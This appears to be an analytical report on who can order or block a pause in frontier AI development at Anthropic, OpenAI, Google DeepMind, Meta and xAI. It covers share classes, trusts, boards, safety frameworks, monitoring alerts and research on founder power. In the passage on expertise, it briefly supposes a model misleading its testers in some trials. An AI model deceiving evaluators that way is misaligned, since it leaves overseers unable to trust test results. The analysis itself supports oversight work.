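The Class F share lapses once the LLC has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. (Reuters also counts founders' successors, which could postpone the lapse by many years.) The general vote then passes to the Class A holders, but they could not take over the company at one meeting. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a later Reuters story on KSL, explains that the board would then become staggered, with three groups of directors serving three-year terms. The trust's share has no expiry date.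 *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) predicts that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that the trust will run it once enough of them have left.

### How far the trust can go, and who can overrule it

The trust has five trustee seats and had filled four by the time of the share sale. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health charity. The others are Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms, which the trust can renew without limit.

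Anthropic's trustees cannot order a pause. The company's prospectus denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) noted. The trust advises the company and chooses directors, who supervise the executives. Shortly before the prospectus appeared, however, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz, described the trust as able to block important decisions under unpublished rules.

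Under the charter in force before the share sale, Anthropic also had to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Loops thought this was meant to let the trust have its directors prevent a step it disliked. The post's examples don't include starting a training run or releasing a model to customers, so for most kinds of pause the trust may depend on what its directors tell it.

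Those directors can form a majority, but one of their four seats has a special rule. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a TechCrunch story, reports that when the trust chooses the "designated" director, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, sits on this committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors there, but it exempts controlled companies, and Anthropic is one because of the trust's power over the board.

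The rule matters because the founders and the trust can each fill three seats without the other, so the designated director could have the deciding vote. If the trust wanted the board to order a pause and the designated director sided with the Amodeis, the trust could try to replace that director. But the committee could refer the change to the staff, whose vote might settle whether the pause happened. This process might take longer than the few weeks in which a training run can finish.

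Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The rule on the designated director supports part of that conclusion, because it lets them keep a sympathetic director in one seat or reject a hostile one. But according to 凤凰网, the trust still nominates that director.

The rules for abolishing the trust have been obscure from the start. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, lawyers who had worked on the trust presented a supermajority of stockholders as a safeguard against the trustees, and said that the required supermajority would grow over time. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published. In June 2026, an academic paper that Fortune (2026)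 covered still held that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

In October, loops found no power in the charter for shareholders to dissolve the trust. The charter allowed Class T shares to be converted into common stock only with the trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes. The author presumed that any such power was in the trust agreement, which was not public.

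The share sale probably made a revolt by investors harder. If a supermajority is counted in general votes, nobody can now reach one without the founders, who hold 50.1% of them. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, have no general votes. The old worry was that investors would abolish the trust to make more money, but they would now need the founders' agreement to do so.

### The chief executive's casting vote

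Before the share sale, Anthropic's chief executive could break a tie on the board if he was also a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. This mattered because the board had six directors and could split evenly. One of the trust's four seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, and it was still vacant in late October. The trust had chosen Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. The Amodeis and the investor Yasmin Razavi held seats that shareholders filled.

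It is unclear whether the casting vote survived in the new certificate of incorporation that Anthropic adopted for the sale. Neither the summary at the front of the prospectus nor the press coverage of the new structure mentions the rule, so confirming it would require reading the certificate itself.

A casting vote would make no difference to many decisions about a pause. If three directors wanted to order Amodei to stop training and three did not, the motion would fail whether or not he had a casting vote. It would help him when he needed the board's approval, for example to sign a large contract or to lift a pause that the board had imposed.

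He would have an obvious conflict of interest in a vote to dismiss him, so the old rule would have denied him the casting vote. If he also had to recuse himself, the trust's three directors would outnumber the remaining two. If he kept his ordinary vote, a three-three split would leave him in office. The trust could remove most of this uncertainty by filling its empty seat, because its four directors could then dismiss a chief executive without the vote of any director the founders had elected.

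### OpenAI and its foundation

OpenAI has no equivalent of the Class F share. In October 2025 it turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the foundation owns 26% of the company but can appoint and remove all its directors. Altman is therefore legally easier to dismiss than Amodei. The company's board can dismiss him, and if it refuses, the foundation can replace the directors.

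The foundation's rights rest partly on commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both officials supervise charities and could have gone to court over the restructuring. They agreed not to object, on conditions that included the following:

- The foundation keeps its power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release.
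- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The chair of the safety committee may not sit on the company's board, and within a year the foundation had to have at least two directors who did not.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice before it makes major changes to its governance.

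The mission rule goes further than the balancing that the law requires of public benefit corporations. An OpenAI director who votes for a pause on safety grounds does not have to weigh the lost revenue. But directors still judge for themselves whether a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause, so the rule protects a majority that favors one but does not ensure that such a majority exists.

Much therefore depends on who the directors are, and many of them sit on both boards, as Altman did when the restructuring took effect. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals would have, but she doubted that people on both boards could easily ignore the potential profits. The foundation gains little from having a director review a training run that the same person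 approved as a member of the company's board.

Two members of the foundation's board have no vote on the company's board, so they can judge its decisions from outside. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI models from human feedback, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends meetings of the company's board without a vote. Both can learn of a dangerous model early and argue for a pause. To replace the company's directors, however, they would need the support of other foundation board members, who may themselves be the directors they want to replace.

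The conditions could also change. One critic told Fortune that if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. Neither Altman nor the company's investors could change it without the attorneys general's consent, but future attorneys general may take a different view of AI.

### Meta, Alphabet and xAI

Meta is the clearest case of founder control, in which a founder or founding group holds enough votes or board seats to prevail over other owners. Most of Zuckerberg's shares have ten votes each, which gives him well over half of the votes and lets him elect every director. The board has the usual right to dismiss him as chief executive, but he could replace the directors who voted for it and have a new board reinstate him. He could resolve a tied board vote in the same way, by replacing directors. Anyone who wanted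 Meta to pause would have to persuade Zuckerberg or apply pressure from outside the company.

Alphabet also has shares with ten votes each, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of them. Together the two have had about half of all the votes in recent years, though neither has had a majority alone. Pichai, the chief executive, has few votes of his own and keeps his job as long as the board wants him. The board's members, in turn, need the founders' support to win election.

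At Google DeepMind, therefore, Pichai can overrule Kavukcuoglu, the board can overrule Pichai, and Page and Brin can replace the board if they agree. Each of them could impose a pause on the people below or cancel one. A forecaster who studies only the head of the laboratory would miss Page and Brin, who have the final say, although they may seldom want to use it.

Musk is chief executive of xAI's parent company, SpaceX, so the parent adds no independent judgment. Reuters reported that SpaceX's sale of shares to the public had concentrated power in his hands. Musk could overrule a head of xAI who wanted to pause, just as Pichai could overrule Kavukcuoglu. Unlike Pichai, who has a board and two founders above him, Musk has most of the power over the board above him.

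| Company | Who elects the directors | Who can dismiss the leader | Who can change the rules | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founder LLC decides three seats and the trust fills four | A majority of the board; the trust's directors are enough if all four seats are full | Several parties, which must agree | A founding group, with a trust as a counterweight |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The company's board, which the foundation can replace | The company and the foundation, within the conditions of the attorneys general | A nonprofit parent |
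| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Alphabet's shareholders; Page and Brin have about half the votes | Alphabet's board can dismiss Pichai, and Pichai can remove the head of the laboratory | Alphabet's board and shareholders | A parent company, with two founders behind it |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | The board, but he can replace its members | The board and Zuckerberg | One person |
| xAI (SpaceX) | SpaceX's shareholders, with power concentrated in Musk | In form, SpaceX's board | SpaceX's board and shareholders, with Musk dominant | One person, through a parent company |

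Nobody inside Meta or xAI can reliably overrule the leader, so his own view of a dangerous model matters a great deal to a forecaster. At Anthropic, it matters how many of the other founders share Amodei's view and what the trust's directors think. The seven founders left OpenAI together and have stayed united for more than five years, so their agreement might make Anthropic behave as if one person controlled it. But unlike Zuckerberg's colleagues, four of them could vote to replace Amodei and his sister on the board if they came to disagree with him about a pause.

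### Do founder votes protect the mission?

Anthropic created the founders' votes to insulate its leaders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. This insulation could be useful during a pause, because holding back a finished model loses revenue immediately, while the harm it prevents may never become visible. Shareholders who saw only the lost revenue could elect directors who promised to release the model. Without the Class F share, they could win three seats and would then need only one of the trust's directors to agree with them.

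Anthropic's prospectus cites times when the company gave up revenue. The company limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities, and decided not to build image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. These decisions show restraint, but they all came before the founders had any special votes. They are therefore weaker evidence that the founders needed 50.1% of the vote to give up revenue than that they will sometimes do so. A better argument for the special votes is that the founders may need them in the future, now that Anthropic has public shareholders who expect profits.

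The votes do not protect the company from its suppliers. Anthropic has commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year after September 2026. Contracts with suppliers also govern when it can draw on some of its financing. Zinner found no sign that any supplier had used these rights to pressure Anthropic. The company also expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sale, more than that year's commitments, so a short pause should not let suppliers dictate terms to it, though a pause of a year or two might.

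Critics answer that if investors can't overrule a founder, they can't correct the founder's mistakes either. They usually cite Meta, where activist shareholders raised the safety of children at annual meetings. The shareholders were asking for more caution, but Zuckerberg could outvote them every time. Meta resisted for years, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter. A founder could likewise outvote investors who asked a frontier AI company to pause.

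The criticism fits Meta better than Anthropic. Zuckerberg's votes decide the whole board, whereas Anthropic's founders decide only three seats. Ordinary investors are also unlikely to press for a pause, because they bear much of its cost and only a small part of the danger. If Anthropic's shareholders had more votes, they would probably use them more often to end a pause than to demand one. The trust is the check that matters, so the stronger objection is about its independence.

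Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the choice of five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped to select the first trustees, which Frazier thought could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Mowshowitz objects that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its members have experience of finance, national security, health and physics, and they might act quickly on fraud or a conflict of interest. They would find it harder to judge whether a model's odd behaviour in testing justifies a delay, and would probably rely on experts inside the company, several of whom are founders.

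The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares in Anthropic. Lichtenberg calculated that a founder could give away up to 98% and still have a say in the Class F vote. As they give shares away, they will have less to gain personally from releasing a model early, which should make a pause easier for them to accept. They will also lose less of their own money if their judgment is poor, and the other shareholders still won't be able to outvote them.

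## Who signs the decision to stop under company safety rules

Directors and trustees usually learn of a dangerous model after people inside the company have tested it, judged the results and decided whether to carry on. Frontier AI companies set out these steps in safety frameworks, which are policies listing the capabilities a company considers dangerous, the safeguards each capability requires and the people who decide. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three frameworks by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that all three had conditions for halting development, but that the companies only intended to explore supervision by boards or outsiders.

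### Anthropic's two signatures

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Its main instrument is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The report covers all the company's released models and the most worrying of its internal ones. A warning becomes a decision in four steps:

1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
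2. Other staff comment on it, and usually some trusted outsiders do too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the staff's comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two people who sign. Read literally, it requires both to approve, so the officer could block a release that the chief executive wanted. Jared Kaplan, who became the officer in October 2024, is also one of the seven founders with a vote in Founder LLC, so Amodei could not disregard him as easily as he could an ordinary subordinate. The policy also has no procedure for reversing their decision. Directors who disagreed would have to use their general authority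 over the executives.

The procedure is stricter when Anthropic argues that a risk is tolerable because other companies' models would pose it anyway. If this argument, called marginal risk analysis, plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. The trust cannot order a pause, but it can refuse approval in this case. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy, which presumably includes deciding whether the argument played a "major" role.

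The trust has sources of information besides the directors it elects. Since April 2026 Anthropic has had to brief it regularly on model training, tests and safeguards. The trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for the choice of reviewers.

### The promise to pause that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, left its executives less choice. It committed the company to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Version 3.0 of the policy, from 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

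Anthropic's reason was that the total danger depends on what every developer does. If one company stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The two remaining promises to delay both concern models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerate AI progress.

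- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

In other cases Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic (2026) said in its changelog that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. In practice this leaves the decision to the two people who sign.

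Critics replied that the thresholds had been useful because they were fixed. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told Time magazine in February 2026 that without them danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm. Anthropic's remaining promises also depend on what it believes about its rivals' unreleased models, and the company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether those promises apply.

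Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had concluded its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an old threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it liked. The announcement helps both sides. A threshold is a poor trigger for a pause if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it, but Anthropic also withdrew its promise just as its models were getting close to one of the thresholds.

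Even under the old policy, Anthropic's leaders had to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold. Now they must also judge whether the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. That judgment depends much more on a leader's attitude to risk, because two people who agree on every test result can still reach different answers.

### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. Staff first test a model and report on its capabilities and safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the reports and recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening the safeguards. The chief executive can also decide without the group, so its members cannot block him by delaying. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision,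 and the board can reverse it or order a different course. OpenAI was still using this version of the framework, version 2 of 15 April 2025, when it assessed its Astra model in August and September 2026.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which is the first step in this process. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). If so, much of the evidence on the most serious risks probably passes through one manager before it reaches the advisory group.

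The framework gives one clear instruction to stop. When a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out such abilities in Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) pointed out that the framework had committed the company to pausing at this threshold.

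OpenAI's pause was partial. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI reported that some Astra training met its new security requirements and that a significant number of other tasks remained paused. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour, was also on hold until OpenAI restarted it on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI formally rated the model Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

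The instruction to halt was only as strict as OpenAI's reading of it, because the company decided when Astra had reached the threshold, which safeguards the threshold required and whether Astra had them. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

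OpenAI also has an exception for competition. If another company releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other company. The framework has no special procedure for this decision, so the chief executive would make it, like other decisions under the framework. At Anthropic, the board and the trust would have to agree. The condition on overall risk is demanding, but one careless company could still give all the others an argument for lowering their standards.

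### Vetoes and automatic stops

OpenAI's newer rules for training runs give more people the power to stop one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the procedure. A colleague looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the file, and each of them can veto the run.

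A veto shared among several people makes a pause more likely than a single signature does. Suppose that each of three reviewers has a 20% chance of objecting to a particular run. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one objects is

1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%

If they always agree, because they have read the same summary or want to please the same boss, it stays at 20%. The dissenting report should help by giving the reviewers a second account of the evidence. But all three work under the chief executive, and it is unclear whether his right to make final decisions under the Preparedness Framework would let him override a veto. When OpenAI published the guidelines, it was still putting them into practice and had not yet turned them into a formal framework.

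Some stops don't need senior approval. Since August 2026, OpenAI's monitoring system has alerted the safety, security and research teams when a model appears to have crossed a critical security boundary. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under the September guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. These rules put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. They remove the leader's control over the first hours of a pause, but not over when to resume.

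### The Safety and Security Committee

Peters reported for The Verge in September 2024 that OpenAI was making its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee with authority to delay model releases over safety concerns. The company's leaders were to brief the committee on the safety tests of major models. Under the Preparedness Framework, it can also demand reports from them. In 2025, the attorneys general made the power to halt a release a condition of OpenAI's restructuring. The September 2026 guidelines would add access to the safety documents for training runs.

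No known public record shows the committee using its power to delay a model. Zico Kolter, its chair, told the Associated Press in late 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to wait until certain safeguards were in place. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI's accounts of the August pause and of Astra's preparation for release mention neither the committee nor the board.

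The committee may still have had some influence by asking for changes privately, or executives might have held Astra back because they expected the committee to object. But an outsider can't tell such influence from inactivity. It seems reasonable for a forecast to assume that the committee could block a release that alarmed its members, but that it has done little to slow OpenAI so far.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

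Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on committees. Under the February 2025 version, which Google revised that September, staff test models for early signs of dangerous capabilities. When a model reaches an alert threshold, they draw up a response plan, and internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council review and approve it. Committees make it harder to trace a decision to one person, but their members are Google employees, whom Pichai could overrule. The 2025 framework also warned that strict security at one company would do much less good if others did not adopt it, and Anthropic later made a similar argument.

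Meta's first framework, also from February 2025, required the company to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" level of risk and not to release one at its "high" level. Research and product teams assess the model, with other reviewers where necessary, and a leadership team then asks for more tests, requires more safeguards or approves the model. Zuckerberg can reverse that team's decision. At xAI, the Risk Management Framework of August 2025 made designated staff responsible for particular risks but gave them no protection from Musk if he disagreed with them.

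### What the law requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but the law does not require the company to name a responsible officer or to have its board approve a model. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

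SB 53 makes a company's promise to pause enforceable until the company withdraws it. The law may also encourage vaguer promises, since it enforces only what a company has committed to. Its whistleblower rules could matter more to a board. Large developers must give staff who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A chief executive cannot legally keep these reports from the board, but a two-week pause could begin and end before the board receives them.

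The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, is more specific. Companies that sign it must assign responsibility for managing severe risks at every level, from the body that supervises management to the teams that build the models. One way to comply is to have a board committee oversee the risks, make senior executives answerable for them, and have an executive who does not also run research or products monitor them. The code does not require companies to publish the names of the people in these roles. Signatories may proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable, but they set the criteria themselves. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security.

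OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, to comply with both the Californian law and the European code. The framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible in the EU, where the Irish company's directors oversee the risks. It refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on releases, and that appendix gives the final decision to the chief executive. So neither SB 53 nor the code takes the decision away from a company's leader. The AI Act could, because it lets the European Commission order a company to restrict or withdraw a model in Europe, but that would be an order from a regulator rather than a check inside the company.

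### Evaluators inside the company

Most of what directors know about a model comes from the executives whose decisions they are supposed to check. Embedded evaluators could give them a second source. An evaluator who can read test results and talk to researchers may notice that a summary for the board left out the worst trial.

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. They publish independently, each within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information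 and ask them to delay publication. Amodei wants American law to require embedded evaluators, and notes that a White House accord has recommended similar steps across the industry.

A delay in publication matters most when a decision is close. If evaluators find a problem a week before a release and their report appears a month later, the public learns of it too late, and so do directors who have only the published version. A redaction can have the same effect if it removes the detail that makes the finding alarming. Boards would benefit more if evaluators could bring them unredacted findings directly, before the executives decide. The scope of the work also matters, because an evaluator whom the company has asked to examine one model may never see the training run that should worry the board.

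Anthropic's policy also provides for outside reviews of Risk Reports, on terms more useful to a board. Reviewers receive a nearly complete report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and they must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. But a review is required only if the trust requests one, or if the report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers also usually see the report after the executives have made their decision.

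### Signs that a written check is weak

One sign is that the leader appoints the adviser. OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or his designate, chooses the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. It also chooses the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. If a member recommends too many delays, leadership can decline to reappoint him when his term ends. Anthropic's policy leaves open who appoints the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company's outside reviewers are in a stronger position, because the executives cannot choose them without the trust's approval.

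The board also learns of the decision after it is made. A duty to inform the board promptly is a weaker check on a reckless leader than on an overcautious one, because a pause is easier to overturn than a refusal to pause.

The people bound by a rule may also be able to change it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework, and the chief executive decides on them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The board could therefore act without the trust's consent to remove the trust's right to approve decisions based on marginal risk, although the trust could respond by replacing directors.

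The timing of a rule change is often revealing. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and its next policy extended the deadline to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had encouraged rushed tests. On 14 May 2025 it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from a security standard, saying the dangers in question did not warrant it. Eight days later it applied that standard to a model for the first time. Both explanations are plausible, but in each case the company relaxed a requirement when it had become inconvenient or was about to apply. Changes can also strengthen a check, as when Anthropic gave the trust its powers over outside reviews in April 2026. A reader can tell the two apart by comparing successive versions of a framework and checking whether a rule became looser shortly before it would have forced the company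 to stop.

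## How founder status and informal power affect decisions

The directors of Anthropic and OpenAI have the formal power to overrule Amodei and Altman, but whether they would use it depends partly on each leader's informal power, the ability to get one's way through expertise, reputation, loyalty or control of information. Directors may hesitate to overrule someone who understands the models much better than they do, and senior staff may side with the founder who hired them. Management researchers have measured some of this informal power and studied how companies perform when their chief executives have a lot of it.

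### Four sources of power

Finkelstein (1992), in *Power in Top Management Teams*, proposed a way to measure the power of executives and tested it on 1,763 top managers in three industries. He distinguished four sources:

- **Position.** A manager has more power if few colleagues outrank him, if he holds several titles and if he earns more than the other executives.
- **Ownership.** This covers the shares that the manager and his family own, and whether he founded the company or is related to its founder.
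- **Expertise.** The measures are how many departments and jobs the manager has worked in, and whether his background fits the company's most pressing problems.
- **Prestige.** This is a manager's standing with outsiders, which Finkelstein measured by seats on the boards of other organisations and by education at elite universities.

Zuckerberg and Amodei are both founders and chief executives, but they get their power from different sources.

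| Source | Zuckerberg at Meta | Amodei at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Chief executive and chair of the board | Chief executive and director; his sister chairs the board |
| Ownership | Well over half of the votes | About 2% of the shares in August 2026, and one of seven votes in Founder LLC |
| Expertise | Built Meta's social networks; relies on others for AI research | Led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic |
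| Prestige | Two decades as one of the best-known founders in technology | A scientific reputation and widely read essays on AI risk |

If Meta's directors objected to a training run, Zuckerberg would not have to persuade them. Amodei might have to persuade his board, but his research expertise would give him an advantage. If a model misled its testers in nine of several hundred trials, a director with a finance background would probably defer to a former head of research on what that result means. Expertise therefore gives a leader influence over how others interpret the evidence, and the board may never hold a vote.

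A dismissed chief executive immediately loses the power of his position, but he usually keeps his shares and takes his expertise, reputation and friendships with him, possibly to a rival. This is one reason OpenAI's board had to reinstate Altman within days of dismissing him in 2023.

Loyalty is less dependable than votes, however, because followers can withdraw it. A leader who relies on his researchers' respect may be able to resist a board that wants to stop work they believe in, but he could lose some of that respect by ordering a long pause they think is pointless. Zuckerberg would keep his votes in either case, although his staff could still resign.

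Finkelstein's measures capture loyalty poorly. Seats on other boards and a degree from a famous university show a manager's standing with the business elite, which may have little to do with his standing among engineers. Zuckerberg, who left Harvard without a degree, might score lower as a result. Later researchers have often relied on data from company filings. *CEO Power and Firm Performance under Pressure* combines seven measures, including the chief executive's share of top executives' pay, his years in the job, his shareholding and whether he also chairs the board. None of the seven directly measures expertise or prestige, so an index like this would underrate a leader whose power comes from his reputation as a scientist. *Top Management Team Power in China* adds political connections to Finkelstein's four sources of power. These connections could matter in America too, since governments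 buy AI models and control the export of advanced chips.

### Powerful chief executives have more extreme results

In *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005) define a powerful chief executive as one who consistently prevails on key decisions even when other executives object. They assume that all executives make errors of judgment. When executives share a decision, they have to compromise, which partly offsets individual errors but also weakens the best ideas. A chief executive who decides alone doesn't have to compromise, so companies with powerful chief executives should have both better and worse results than other companies, whatever their average.

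A simple model shows how much sharing a decision can help. Suppose that *n* executives have an equal say, that each one's judgment has an error with standard deviation σ, and that the correlation between any two executives' errors is ρ. If the group acts on the average of their judgments, then

variance of the group's error = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If four executives' errors are unrelated, the standard deviation of the group's error is half that of one person deciding alone. If the four think alike and ρ is 0.8, it is only about 8% lower than one person's. Seven co-founders who share a view of AI might therefore correct one another much less than seven people with unrelated errors would. Adams and colleagues also mention experiments in which groups made riskier choices than their members would have made alone, so sharing a decision does not always moderate it.

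Their sample contained 336 companies from the 1998 Fortune 500, with data from 1992 to 1999. They left out financial firms and utilities, and looked for three signs of power:

- The chief executive was a founder (9% of the yearly observations).
- He was the only executive on the board (29%).
- He was both chair and president, or chaired a company that had no president or chief operating officer (41%).

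Founder status had the clearest effect on how much share returns varied. When a founder was in charge, the part of a company's monthly share return that the general market did not explain was on average 18.5% larger, whether it was a gain or a loss. Over the whole period, share returns at founder-led companies were about 22% more volatile. The unexplained part of the monthly return was 4.6% larger when the chief executive was the only executive on the board, and combining titles had no clear effect. Powerful chief executives did not do worse on average, and founder-led companies were more profitable and had higher valuations.

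Adams and colleagues used experts' ratings of how much discretion managers have in different industries. They found that all three signs of power were associated with more variable share returns in high-discretion industries, but that power made virtually no difference in low-discretion ones, such as petroleum products. The leaders of frontier AI companies probably have enough discretion for the high-discretion result to apply.

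Volatile results might themselves give a chief executive more power, for example if a company in trouble puts one person in charge so that it can act faster. To test for this, Adams and colleagues used founders' deaths, which rule founders out as chief executives but should not affect a company's results years later in any other way. When they used only the differences in founder status that they could predict from these deaths and from the number of founders, the estimated effect on volatility grew. This makes it more likely that power causes the variability. But a founder took or left the top job in only about 1% of the yearly observations, so the study provides little evidence about how the same company behaves with and without its founder.

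One measure of power, the chief executive's involvement in choosing new directors, was not linked to more variable company results. He was involved in 40% of the yearly observations, either because he sat on the nominating committee or because there was none. Adams and colleagues suggest that outside directors have little influence on daily decisions because they depend on the chief executive for information, and that his power over other executives matters more. If so, a forecaster should ask which executives can argue with the leader before a decision reaches the board. Of the three signs of power, Amodei shows only founder status.

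### Why a wider spread is worse when the stake is a catastrophe

Shareholders can tolerate variable results because they can spread their money over many companies and can lose no more than they invested. But nothing can offset an irreversible catastrophe, and most of its victims would own no shares in the company that caused it.

A small increase in the spread of leaders' judgments can greatly increase the chance of a very bad decision. Suppose that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause, and that leaders judge its danger correctly on average but make errors that follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A leader goes ahead if he underestimates the danger by more than *m*, the amount by which it exceeds the level that justifies a pause. Then

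P(going ahead) = Φ(−m/σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. If *m* is 2 and σ is 1, the chance of going ahead is 2.3%. If σ is 20% larger, the chance is 4.8%. The average judgment is the same, but the disastrous mistake has become twice as likely. For a more obvious danger, with *m* equal to 3, the chance rises from 0.13% to 0.62%, more than four times as much.

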